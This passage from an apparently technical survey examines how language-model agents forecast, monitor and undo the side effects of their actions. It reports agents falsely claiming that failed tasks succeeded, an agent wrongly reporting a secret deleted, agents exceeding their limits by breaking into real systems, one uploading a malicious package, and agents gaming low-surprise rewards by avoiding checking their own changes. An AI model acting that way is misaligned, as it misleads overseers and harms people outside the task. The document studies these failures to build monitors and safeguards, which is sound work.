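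Poor forecasts appear to be only part of the problem, since replacing them with an action's actual immediate result helped one of three agents. Zhao and colleagues first ran actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and used the results to decide whether to block them. Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety adherence rose from 72.2 with ordinary forecasts to 82.4, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 85.1 to 84.7 and GLM-5.3-Flash's from 74.5 to 73.8.

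Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, tested perfect forecasts in a different setting. Their agent proposed three actions at each step, and a judge using the same language model chose one. To produce the judge's forecasts, the researchers saved the state of a virtual computer, tried each action, took screenshots and restored the saved state. They also gave some agents a tutorial for the task. The table shows the percentage of 360 desktop tasks that Qwen3-VL-32B completed within 50 steps. The forecasts looked two steps ahead.

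| What the judge saw | Without a tutorial | With a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 47.4 | 57.4 |
| A forecast in words | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| Real future screenshots | 50.6 | 57.7 |

Real screenshots added about three percentage points without a tutorial but almost nothing with one. With a tutorial, written forecasts made the agent perform worse, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to invented details. A good tutorial already explains what each step should do, so the judge has less need to see the result in advance.

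However, they measured task completion, and a tutorial is a poor guide to side effects. It can describe what clearing a cache normally does, but not that this particular cache contains a file a colleague needs. A forecast based on the actual disk might help identify such a file, but the study doesn't test this.

### Do agents ignore or misread the forecasts?

An accurate forecast helps only if the agent uses it well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a copy of their environment in which they could try actions safely. In games, navigation and robot tasks, six models did worse on average with this option, and two did slightly better. The share of tasks in which a model used the copy ranged from 7% to nearly 100%. Forcing the models to use it lowered performance further. Runs with more simulations tended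 to succeed less often, because the agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress.

Those models included GPT-4o and GPT-5, but newer ones behave similarly. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, agents requested optional forecasts in 25% to 47% of digital workflows and in at most 16% of household tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one in a household task. In digital workflows, agents usually changed their next action after receiving a forecast, but these changes replaced an unsafe action with a safe one at a recorded rate of at most 20%.

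Sometimes an agent treated a forecast as permission to act. In one case, an agent prepared a compliance report, asked for a forecast and received a risk score of zero. It filed the report, and the benchmark then found that the agent had broken an access rule. In another case, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model's forecast still mentioned the live strip but put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

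Nguyen and colleagues found a related weakness when they used a language model to sort 2,116 failures that occurred even with real future screenshots. The most common problem was that the agent could not tell whether it had completed the task. The second most common was that the judge misunderstood how much progress an action would make, and often chose to repeat an action that had already failed.

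How much a forecast helps depends on the model that uses it. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, gave the same predicted phone screens to different models and asked them to choose the next action. Claude Opus 4.8's choices matched the correct recorded action 2.5 percentage points more often than the agent's own first choice did, while those of the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched it 1.4 points less often.

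They then trained a model to rank actions directly, without seeing any predicted screens. Adding them changed its ranking score by less than 0.001, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) is a partial counterexample. It reports consistent gains from a model that predicts only the consequences relevant to the choice, instead of the whole next screen.

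### Does a warning alone make agents cautious?

An agent can score well on safety by doing very little. General safety instructions were enough to make GPT-4o comply on all 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, but it completed only one. A predictive guardrail might have a similar effect if its warnings merely discourage the agent from acting.

When Zhao and colleagues corrupted the forecasts by replacing the explanation with unrelated text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains can persist without meaningful predictions.

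That conclusion needs a qualification, because the unrelated text replaced only the explanation. The guardrail kept its original verdict on whether the action was risky, so it could still block the same actions. Three other tests also kept the verdict but deleted the explanation, damaged its key words or replaced it with filler. These tests show that Qwen3.5-27B did not need the explanation to stay within its permissions, although it probably needed it to find another way of finishing the task. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, deleting the explanation, damaging its key words or replacing it with unrelated text lowered both safety and completion, so the content did matter to that agent.

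Only one corruption reversed the verdict, so that the guardrail blocked actions it had predicted to be safe and allowed those it had predicted to be risky. For Qwen3.5-27B, safety adherence unexpectedly rose to 90.1, while completion fell to 13.7. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, safety adherence reached 100 and completion fell to 4.7. Presumably the reversed guardrail blocked most proposed actions because most of them were harmless.

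Caution alone can therefore produce a high safety score, but it doesn't explain every gain. With ordinary forecasts, blocking raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety by 8 points and lowered its completion by only about 1 point. The evidence supports all three explanations to some degree, and their importance differs between agents.

### Changing the state instead of blocking

Blocking an action is a crude response when the action would be right in different circumstances. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a product, and the website adds a warranty to the basket. The agent has to check out to buy the product, but doing so now would also buy the warranty. Yang and colleagues built a guardrail called Veer that removes the warranty first and then lets the agent continue.

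Veer works out what the user has authorised from the original instruction, and nothing on the website can extend that authorisation. Before each action, it predicts the consequences and checks whether the user authorised them. If the user did not, Veer identifies the part of the page that would cause the problem, decides what should change and what should stay the same, and plans the whole correction before making any changes. Each planned step includes an expected effect, such as a data-sharing switch being off. After each step, Veer compares the expected effect with the page. If they differ, it drops the rest of the plan and makes a new one from what it now observes.

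On TrickyArena tasks with a single trick, Veer reduced the trick's success rate from 29.5% to 4.5%, and the agent completed 86.4% of its tasks. When Yang and colleagues made Veer block actions instead of correcting the page, completion fell to 51.1%. Planning the whole correction in advance mattered much less. Without it, tricks succeeded in 6.8% of the 88 tasks, only two more than with it.

Veer's check after each step compares prediction with observation, but only for Veer's own corrections. The main experiments never removed this check alone, so they don't show how much it contributed. The check also looks only for the change that the correction needs. If switching off data sharing also deleted the user's saved addresses, Veer would detect the deletion only if it had listed the addresses as something to preserve.

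### What a comparison after the action would need

These studies mostly test whether a forecast helps an agent choose or block an action. A forecast that doesn't help with that decision may still be useful for checking the result afterwards. For example, if an agent predicts that two ways of clearing a cache will each free 10 GB, the forecast gives it no reason to prefer either, but the agent can still compare the prediction with the 14 GB it later observes. None of the studies measured this use of a general forecast, so any claims about what it requires are inferences.

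The forecast must consist of statements that an observation could contradict. A risk score of zero can't be compared with a list of files, and neither can a prediction that an action "advances the task". Alongside its risk score, SafePred's world model already produces a list of screen elements it predicts will appear or disappear, which is more suitable. The agent would have to store such a list before acting, so that the result could not influence the prediction.

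The forecast must also cover what should stay the same. A guardrail can focus on known risks, but a comparison can reveal an unforeseen effect only if the forecast implies that it won't happen. If the deletion had also removed a colleague's files, the forecast "The cache folder will be empty" would still have been true, but "No files outside the cache folder will change" would have been false.

Immediate effects can be forecast one step ahead, where Zhao and colleagues found the models more reliable. Delayed effects require forecasts for a specific date, like the one about tomorrow's jobs, and there is only weak evidence that language models can make these well.

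Accuracy is probably the hardest requirement. If a forecast makes 20 independent statements and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of ordinary actions would produce at least one false mismatch. To reduce this to 5%, each statement would have to be right about 99.7% of the time. Predicting ranges instead of exact values would help, but wide ranges, like loose thresholds, would hide more side effects.

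## Do language-model agents notice when results differ from what they expected?

Predictive guardrails have little use for a forecast once the action has run. A system published in October 2026 keeps the forecast and compares it with the result, which makes it the closest known implementation of the method. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* describes the system, called E-Ledger, and a training procedure, WorldAbduct, that improves it. (A harness is the software around a language model that runs its tools and manages its memory.)

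### The State Diff Agent

The comparison belongs to the training procedure, which works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action and lists the changes it expects. In business tasks, each entry names a table, a field and a new value, and marks the change as direct or as a side effect.
2. The harness stores the list. The model that later records what happened never sees it, so the forecast can't influence the record.
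3. A program checks the action against company policy and may block it or ask for more information.
4. If the action runs, the recording model updates a ledger of known facts from the tool's response.
5. After the run, another model compares the forecast, the response and the ledger. It can propose a new instruction for the agent, a hypothesis about a hidden rule, or no change.
6. If it proposes a hypothesis, a further model tests it by experiment in a fresh copy of the environment. Only rules that pass enter the ledger.

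In the version for simulated science tasks, the model in step 5 (named "State Diff Agent" in its instructions) compares the forecast with details such as the agent's location and inventory and which doors are open. It must ignore the task's score.

The finished agent still writes forecasts while it works, but no separate component compares them with the results or flags mismatches. The agent learned about its environment from such comparisons beforehand.

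The main test used World of Workflows, a set of 50 tasks in the business software ServiceNow, such as registering equipment and transferring it between employees. Some actions have hidden effects. For example, moving an author to another department can flag that author's articles. The researchers used 20 tasks for training, 10 for choosing between versions of the harness and 20 for the final test.

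WorldAbduct examines the training runs in four ways. The researchers tested each way separately with the model GLM-5.3-Flash:

| What the harness learned from | Tasks completed | Runs without a policy violation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45% | 85% | 30% |
| Comparing forecasts with responses | 70% | 85% | 55% |
| Reviewing blocked actions | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Judging whether the goal was met | 85% | 80% | 65% |
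| Looking for signs of hidden changes | 70% | 95% | 65% |
| All four | 80% | 95% | 75% |

Comparing forecasts with responses raised the number of completed tasks from 9 to 14 out of 20, but the number of runs without violations stayed at 17. Each version ran only once, so differences of one or two tasks mean little. Still, the comparison seems to have helped the agent complete more tasks without making it safer.

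Looking for signs of hidden changes improved safety more. This method searches the whole run for facts that matter to a policy and may have changed unseen, then works backwards to the actions that could have changed them, rather than comparing each forecast with the response.

The harness is therefore designed to complete tasks within policy, and it mainly checks for side effects that could make a later action break a rule. It would probably ignore a hidden change that no policy mentions, much as the planning agents ignored oil that didn't block the truck's route.

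In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, the full WorldAbduct method succeeded at 43 of 60 test tasks, compared with 15 for an agent without the harness. A rival method that learned only from visible changes succeeded at 42. In the business tasks, with the same model, WorldAbduct completed 75% without a violation, compared with 45% for the rival. Testing for hidden effects seems to help most when the tools' output includes little information about what they changed.

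### A price that the agent never checked

One training task shows why comparing a forecast with a tool's response can miss a side effect. The agent had to register six pieces of equipment at stated prices. It registered a server at $10,500, and the software confirmed that the record existed without mentioning the price. About a second later, a hidden rule changed the price to $12,575. The agent never read the record again, so it had no observed price to compare with its forecast. Even if it had checked immediately, it would probably have seen the correct price.

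WorldAbduct learned of the problem from an evaluator that knew the right answer. The evaluator stopped at the first wrong price and didn't mention the other five, so the first hypothesis was that the rule applied only above $10,000. To test this, a model registered more equipment at $9,000 and $10,000 and found stored prices of $10,850 and $12,000. All three results fit the same formula:

stored price = 1.15 × submitted price + 500.

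Further tests showed that the rule also applied to other equipment, and that a price stayed correct once the agent changed it back. The harness stored the rule with advice to check each price after registering an item.

Such experiments are fairly reliable. Across four language models, WorldAbduct tested 64 hypotheses and confirmed 58, eight of them after revision. Merging duplicates left 54 rules, which the researchers compared with the software's real rules. They judged 49 fully correct and five partly correct; those five described the right effect but not exactly when it occurs. Adding hypotheses without testing them left task completion at 80% but lowered the share of runs without a violation from 95% to 85%.

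The experiments also take many interactions, an average of 13 to 19 per hypothesis depending on the model. They require a copy of the environment in which the agent can safely create and alter records. In the disk example, the agent might have such a copy, but it would have no evaluator to report that a colleague's file was missing.

### Commands that change before they run

Comparing a forecast with the result assumes that the command the agent issued is the one that ran. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this is often false on Windows. A command passes through several layers of software before it reaches the program that carries it out, and each layer can alter it. To see what arrived without running the command, the researchers replaced the final program with one that reported the text it received. They then used the receiving program's rules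 to decide whether the meaning had changed.

All 10 harnesses tested in the study altered some commands. The study also collected 47,828 commands from six developers working on Windows and examined 11,982 that were at particular risk of being altered, for example because they were very long or contained quotation marks. About 10% of these changed in transit. Claude Code's Bash tool, which passes commands to the system, altered 12% of the at-risk commands it handled, often by merging pairs of backslashes. Of the 663 commands altered in this way that ran, 535 did the wrong thing with no reported error.

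The problem is much less common on Linux. Every command that harnesses passed directly to the shell there arrived intact, including in a separate set of 161,214 commands.

On some Windows systems, a name that contains a space can lose its quotation marks and be read as two names. In principle, a command to delete a folder called "old cache" could then delete two other folders, "old" and "cache". The agent's forecast would be right for the command it wrote, but the system would have run a different one. The agent's own record would show nothing wrong, so it could find the damage only by checking the disk.

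Language-model agents often don't check the results of their actions. In one test, 13 models each tried three times to save a code change with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the intended message was saved in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent wrongly reported success. In a larger set of tests, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed. These tasks were designed to trigger the problem, so the figures don't show how often agents make false reports in ordinary work.

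Even when the system reports an error, the agent may look for the cause in the wrong place. In the developers' sessions, 426 commands failed with Bash or Python parsing errors. Yang and colleagues traced 306 of these failures to changes made to the commands between the agent and the interpreter, but each error message referred to the agent's own text. In controlled tests, agents responded to such messages by rewriting commands they had written correctly.

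An outside reviewer can make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts of 102 failures and asked what had caused them. The model attributed 97 to the agent. Human reviewers, whose judgments were in some cases corrected by evidence from running the command, attributed 56 to changes made to the command after the agent sent it. The transcripts show the command the agent sent and the result it received, but not the command that arrived.

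### Assuming that a command worked

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, to move files into a new folder. According to Gupta's analysis, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Each file took the missing folder's name and overwrote the one before it, so only the last would remain. The agent discovered the loss only when it looked for the files later.

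A false belief that a step has worked is sometimes called an execution hallucination. It resembles some paralysed patients' claim that they have just moved an arm. Gemini CLI could easily have avoided the mistake by checking that the new folder existed before moving any files.

Sometimes an action removes the agent's ability to check its result. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual computers. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make them fail. One researcher emailed an agent a made-up password and later asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting messages, so it suggested resetting its whole email account. After the researcher agreed, the agent reset the account and reported that the secret was gone.

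The reset had deleted only the email setup on the agent's computer, and the agent's owner found the message still in the online mailbox. The reset did not have its intended effect, but it had a large side effect, because the agent could no longer use email until the owner reinstalled it. The agent also couldn't open the mailbox to test its claim. It would have needed to plan, before acting, how to check the result.

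In another case, a researcher asked an agent to list all the emails from a 12-hour period. The agent listed six, then returned 18 when the researcher asked it to cross-check. It had been able to find the missing emails all along, but didn't until it was questioned. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, so they don't estimate how common these failures are.

### False beliefs about the starting state

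A forecast can also be wrong because the agent is mistaken about the situation before it acts. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied 4,398 runs of a coding agent and found that 9,595 of its 120,801 actions relied on a false assumption, such as that a missing file existed. At least one such mistake occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones.

Their detector, also called StateMirror, looks for these mistakes before an action runs. It reads the proposed command or code and lists the facts that the action takes for granted. If φ(*a*) is this list for action *a*, and *s* is the current state, the detector computes

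*H*(*a*, *s*) = the facts in φ(*a*) that are false in *s*.

If *H* contains anything, the agent receives a warning. For example, a command to run the script "reproduce.py" requires a file with that name in the current folder, so the detector looks for one. PLANEX also tested conditions before each action, but people had to list them for each type of action, whereas StateMirror extracts many of them from the command itself.

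Shan and colleagues tested the detector on 2,508 actions, of which 1,401 contained a real mistake. It found 1,011 of the mistakes and raised 64 false alarms. Its precision, the share of warnings that were correct, was 0.940. Its recall was 0.722. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.940 × 0.722 / (0.940 + 0.722) = 0.817.

The best of three language models scored 0.604 when it judged the same actions from a summary of the files. It took a median of about 18 seconds per judgement, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror. For this kind of mistake, checking the actual state works much better than asking a model to reason about it.

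The precision would probably be lower in everyday use, because more than half of the actions in the test contained a mistake, compared with about 8% in the earlier set of runs. At that lower rate, 79 of every 1,000 actions would be mistaken, and the detector would find 57 of them. If it raised false alarms at the same rate as in the test (64 of 1,107 sound actions), it would also flag about 53 of the other 921, so about half of its warnings would be correct. This estimate is pessimistic, because the sound actions in the test were ones that had looked like failures.

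StateMirror also missed more mistakes in runs that eventually succeeded, where its recall was 0.532. Many of those mistakes involved temporary files or facts available only while a program is running.

Most of the detected mistakes would have become apparent anyway, because a command that needs a missing file usually produces an error. But in 79 tasks, the early warnings reduced running time by 15.8% and the amount of text the model processed by 11.8%.

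A false belief is more likely to cause a serious side effect if the command can still run. In the junctions case, the links existed, so a check for missing folders would have passed. The agent would have needed a check for links that led outside the test copy. StateMirror's design allows for new kinds of check, but someone has to think of each one in advance.

### Evidence that agents explained away

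An agent may notice that something is wrong and still dismiss it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into the real computer systems of three organisations. The models had instructions to attack simulated targets and believed they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access.

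In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published an assessment of the models' behaviour. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, but found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

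The models had in effect been told to expect no effects on anyone outside the test. An agent can keep such a belief despite evidence against it. Suppose it starts 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees something 20 times as likely in a real system. The odds that the system is real rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises the odds to 400:99, or about 80%.

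If the agent reasons that a good simulation would look exactly like this, it treats the evidence as equally likely whether the situation is simulated or real, and the probability stays at 1% however much more it sees. This reasoning has some basis, because test designers do try to make simulations realistic. But even at 17%, the agent would have a strong reason to stop, because other people would suffer the consequences if it was wrong.

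Reviewers can also miss such incidents when they check the records afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case. Anthropic later extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. It also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to its transcripts and employees for a separate investigation.

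### Do outside verifiers find unrequested side effects?

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes the Universal Verifier, which reviews an agent's actions and screenshots after a task and checks for unrequested side effects in a separate step. In one example, a user wanted to compare two shops' delivery options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in a shopping cart.

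The verifier rarely accepts a failed run. On 140 runs labelled by experts, it classed 1% of failures as successes and 32% of successes as failures. On another 106 runs, the figures were 8% and 31%. These figures measure how accurately it judged whole tasks, but the study doesn't measure how accurately the separate step finds side effects, so the share it misses is unknown.

The Universal Verifier reported between 0.2 and 2 side effects per 100 runs across three sets of web tasks and two agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* found unauthorised changes far more often, although in different kinds of task. It compared records of what changed, whereas the Universal Verifier relies largely on screenshots, which omit anything that happens off screen. Side effects may have been rare in the web tasks, the verifier may have missed many of them, or both.

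The verifier reported false or unsupported claims much more often, between 40 and 108 per 100 runs. To find them, it scores each run twice, first from the text record of the agent's actions and then with the screenshots. A difference between the scores can reveal a claim that the evidence doesn't support. This works well for checking reports like the one about the deleted password, but it won't reveal a side effect that appears in neither the report nor the screenshots.

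Human reviewers also missed failures. In the study of 106 runs, reviewers judged each run before seeing the verifier's reasoning. After seeing it, they changed 34 of their judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. One reviewer said they had given too much credit to runs that looked mostly correct. Labels from people who see a run only once may therefore be a poor standard for measuring how well a verifier finds side effects.

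### Do models keep a copy of what they intended?

In all of these systems, an agent has to write down its forecast to compare it with the result later. The nervous system, by contrast, produces an efference copy automatically. A language model might have something similar, because it writes one token at a time and its internal activity at each token remains available when it processes later text. In principle, it could compare the word it was about to write with the word that appeared.

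In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice when their output differs from what they expected. Lindsey gave a model a sentence about a crooked painting, asked for a word that came to mind, and filled in "bread" as the model's answer. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident.

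Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern representing bread to the model's internal activity before the word appeared. The model now often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. The visible text was the same in both conditions, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal activity. This resembles how the comparator model explains people's sense of agency.

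The ability appears to be unreliable. In a related experiment in the same paper, models had to notice that Lindsey had added a concept to their internal activity and then name it. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in that test, succeeded only about 20% of the time. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Hahami and colleagues repeated this naming experiment, but not the one with the filled-in word. They obtained the same rate with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but its performance fell sharply when they asked about the added concept in slightly different ways. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

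It is also unclear whether the added pattern works as an intention. It may only make "bread" seem likely in the conversation, which leads the model to accept the word. This is a serious objection to calling the result introspection, but it matters less for a comparator, which needs only a stored expectation to compare with what happens.

A bigger limitation for detecting side effects is that the experiment concerns only the words a model writes. In the tests with quotation marks, the models apparently wrote the commands they intended, and the changes came later, so comparing the intended words with the actual ones would have found no error. To detect the damage, a model would also have to remember what it expected the command to do and compare that with the state of the computer afterwards. Lindsey's experiments didn't test whether models can do this.

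## Who should make the comparison, and what should a mismatch trigger?

The agent that acts can check its own results, or designers can give the job to a separate model or to an ordinary program that compares the system before and after the action.

| Who compares | Information available | Cost | Errors shared with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its forecast, its plan and its reasons | One more look at the result | Nearly all, including false beliefs about what its command did |
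| A separate model | Whatever the designers pass on | At least one more model call per check | Those that come from the same records or similar training |
| A program | Exact differences in the places it covers | Time and storage for lists or copies | Few, but it misses whatever its designers left out |

An agent that checks its own actions has the most information about its plan, such as why it chose a particular folder. But after a bad action, it usually still holds the beliefs that led to it. A coding agent that mistook Windows junctions for ordinary folders when planning a deletion would probably make the same mistake when reviewing the result.

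A separate model can avoid this if it has different information. If it reads only the agent's own record of the work, it may repeat the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent and the separate model each miss 30% of side effects. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 9%. But if half of each one's misses are effects that never appear in the records they both read, and the rest are independent, together they miss about 18%.

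A program that lists changed files doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about junctions. In the junctions case, it would have listed about 55,550 deleted files if it covered the live files. If its designers had pointed it only at the test copy, it would have missed the damage. The list also reveals a mismatch only when compared with a forecast of 7,300 deletions or a request to leave the live files alone.

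The three arrangements can work together. The agent could write the forecast, a program could list the changes, and a separate model could compare that list with both the forecast and the request. This is an inference from their separate strengths, and no published study seems to have tested the combination for detecting side effects.

### Reviewing only the actions that change something

Using a second model to review every step is expensive. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, reduce the cost by separating actions that only read information from actions that change something. Their system, SpecAgent, appeared in October 2026 and works as follows:

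1. A small model works on the task and immediately runs any reads, such as looking up an order.
2. When it proposes an action that would change something, such as a refund, the system holds that action.
3. A large model reads the recent steps together and accepts them up to the first one it considers wrong.
4. If it accepts them all, the held action runs. Otherwise the large model replaces the rejected step, and the small model continues from there.

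A large model can read a record much faster than it can write one, so reviewing takes less time than doing the whole task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Tasks | Small model alone | SpecAgent | Large model alone | SpecAgent's time, relative to the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 80.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 41% |
| Retail customer service | 80.4 | 87.7 | 88.6 | 54% |
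| Business workflows | 6.8 | 10.5 | 15.2 | 57% |
| Food delivery | 34.0 | 44.5 | 48.0 | 69% |

These figures measure task completion, not side effects, and the large model reviews each held action without seeing its result. The figures still suggest which actions a monitor should check. When the researchers extended the review to reads or to replies to customers, retail tasks took 2.5 to 3 times as long and the success rate fell.

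Wang and colleagues also tested AgentCollab, a system in which the acting model judges its own progress and hands over to the large model when it finds none. On business workflows, AgentCollab completed 7.3% of tasks and took three times as long as the large model alone. On food deliveries, it completed 50%, more than either SpecAgent or the large model. AgentCollab and SpecAgent differ in more than who does the checking, so we can't tell from these results whether self-checking is worse.

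### Rewarding small errors

Rewarding an agent for small prediction errors, so that it causes fewer surprises, can improve its behaviour because careful actions tend to have predictable results. It can also encourage harmful actions whose results are easy to predict. Suppose the disk agent can either clean the cache, with a forecast that is usually wrong by a gigabyte or two, or erase the whole disk, whose size it knows exactly. The agent would usually earn more reward for erasing the disk, because its prediction error would be smaller.

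Experiments with surprise-minimising agents show both the benefits and the risks. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents for reaching familiar states. Each agent estimates how likely a state *s* is from the states it has visited so far in the current run, and receives

reward = log *p*(*s*),

where *p*(*s*) is the estimated probability. A state with a probability of 50% gives a reward of −0.7, and one with a probability of 1% gives −4.6. This measures how unfamiliar a state is, not how far a forecast missed, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about prediction errors.

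With no other reward, the agents learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, because a board that fills up looks unlike earlier ones. They also learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Berseth and colleagues suggest that such a reward might also discourage unusual behaviour that designers didn't intend.

In all of these settings, an agent that does nothing soon gets into trouble. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) tested the method in a building where some rooms were empty and others had lights that changed colour at random. The agent could see only a small area around it, and it avoided seeing the lights by staying in the empty rooms or turning to face the wall. In several video games, it hid from enemies and scored poorly. A disk agent with this kind of reward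 would have a reason not to look inside the folders it had changed.

The reward can also affect other people. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies the method to a system that influences office workers' energy use. Rewarding the system for low surprise in effect rewards it for keeping their energy use steady from day to day. The paper describes this stability as desirable, but the same reward would work against a change the workers wanted.

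### The dark room objection

Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated a similar difficulty called the dark room problem. According to one theory, the brain basically works to minimise prediction error or surprise. Critics ask why, in that case, people don't spend their lives in a dark room where nothing unexpected happens.

One reply is that surprise depends on what an agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that evolution and experience lead agents to expect things such as being well fed, so most would find life in a dark room very surprising. Sun and Firestone object that a person in a dark room can easily predict getting hungrier, so hunger produces no prediction error that would make the person leave.

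Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that the brain has some innate predictions about the body and gives them great weight. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, explain how this would work. Someone who optimistically predicts a full stomach but has an empty one can remove the error by eating. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, add that minimising error over the long term requires exploration, which also leads out of the room.

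Innate predictions don't solve the problem for an artificial agent, because someone still has to think of them. Designers could give the disk agent a fixed prediction that colleagues' files will still exist, which it must make true and may not revise, but that prediction would in effect be a goal.

The appeal to exploration has some experimental support. In a maze built by Berseth and colleagues, agents accepted more surprise at first while they searched for the doors to a safe room, then experienced much less. But they reached the room only after the researchers added a separate reward for exploring.

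### Protecting the comparison

An agent can also reduce the error afterwards by changing its account of what it expected, even without intending to deceive. People often misremember their predictions once they know the outcome, and a model that has already learned from a result can't easily reconstruct its earlier forecast.

The simplest protection is to store the forecast before the action runs, where the agent can't edit it. The system should also reject forecasts too vague to be proved wrong. A forecast of "between 0 and 1,000 GB" would fit almost any deletion, so designers could limit the width of the range based on the agent's past errors.

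The reference for what would have happened otherwise needs the same protection. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an agent for the risk of each action, relative to a safe default that a contract fixes in advance:

charge = risk of the action − risk of the safe default.

The safe default for sending an email is saving a draft. For deleting a database table, it is recording the proposed deletion without carrying it out. If the risk of sending an email is valued at $50 and the risk of saving a draft at $2, the operator pays the difference, $48. An operator who could choose the reference action afterwards might pick sending another email, with a risk valued at $45, and pay only $5.

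The system deducts each charge from a budget. If an action's largest possible charge exceeds the remaining budget, the system blocks the action, replaces it with the safe default or asks a person. The method depends on good risk estimates, which could come from a simulator, a world model or records of past actions. Chen's paper contains only the theory and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

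Designers should also keep the prediction error out of the agent's reward. The forward model can still learn from the error, as long as the agent gains nothing by making it smaller. But a company can select for small errors without rewarding them, for example by training ten versions of an agent and releasing the one with the fewest alarms. Using a separate forecaster helps, because a model that doesn't choose the actions has less opportunity to make its forecasts come true.

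These protections don't help if the agent correctly predicts the harm. If it erases the disk on purpose, for example, the result matches its prediction. So the monitor also has to compare the result with the request, which was only to free 10 GB.

### Stopping and investigating

When the monitor finds a mismatch, the easiest response is usually to stop making changes. In the junctions case, a monitor that checked the list of deleted files after every thousand deletions could have stopped the agent within a thousand files of the first mistake. Stopping can also do damage, for example if it leaves a database half converted, so designers need to choose safe stopping points.

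The agent can keep reading while the monitor holds any further changes, much as SpecAgent separates reads from changes. The agent or a separate model can then find out which program deleted each file and whether anyone still needs it. Somebody has to classify the tools correctly, because some apparent reads also change things, as when opening an email marks it as read.

### Undoing the action

*Planarian*, which appeared in September 2026, describes a system that can return an agent's working environment to an earlier point. The agent works in a sandbox, and the system takes snapshots of the sandbox's files and running programs between the agent's actions. It can't take a snapshot of most outside services, so it records how to reverse each change there. For a database, it does this in three steps:

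1. It saves the current values of the rows that the command will affect.
2. It runs the command.
3. It records which rows the command affected.

To roll back, the system reverses the database changes, starting with the latest, then restores the files and programs. The agent keeps its record of the failed attempt, so it can avoid repeating the mistake.

Snapshots and rollback added 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks, less than 3% for 16 software-configuration tasks and 3% for 50 database tasks. Saving a full copy each time added 20% to the system-administration tasks and 59% to the configuration tasks. The overhead of snapshots and rollback is low partly because the system saves only what has changed, and does much of this while the agent waits for the language model's next response. The tests replayed recorded runs, so they measured the added time but not whether anyone would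 notice a mistake in time to undo it.

The saved rows could also help detect side effects, because they show what a command changed. A monitor could compare them to the forecast with little extra work, though the researchers didn't test this.

In the disk example, being able to undo the deletion conflicts with its goal of freeing space. The snapshot preserves the deleted files, so the deletion frees no space until someone discards the snapshot. The monitor has to make its comparison before then, and it has to compare lists of files because the amount of free space won't have changed yet.

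Rollback can also destroy other people's work. If a colleague has changed the same database row since the agent did, restoring the old value would overwrite the colleague's change. *Planarian* assumes that nobody else can change the data the agent uses, which is often untrue on a shared server.

### Effects that cannot be undone

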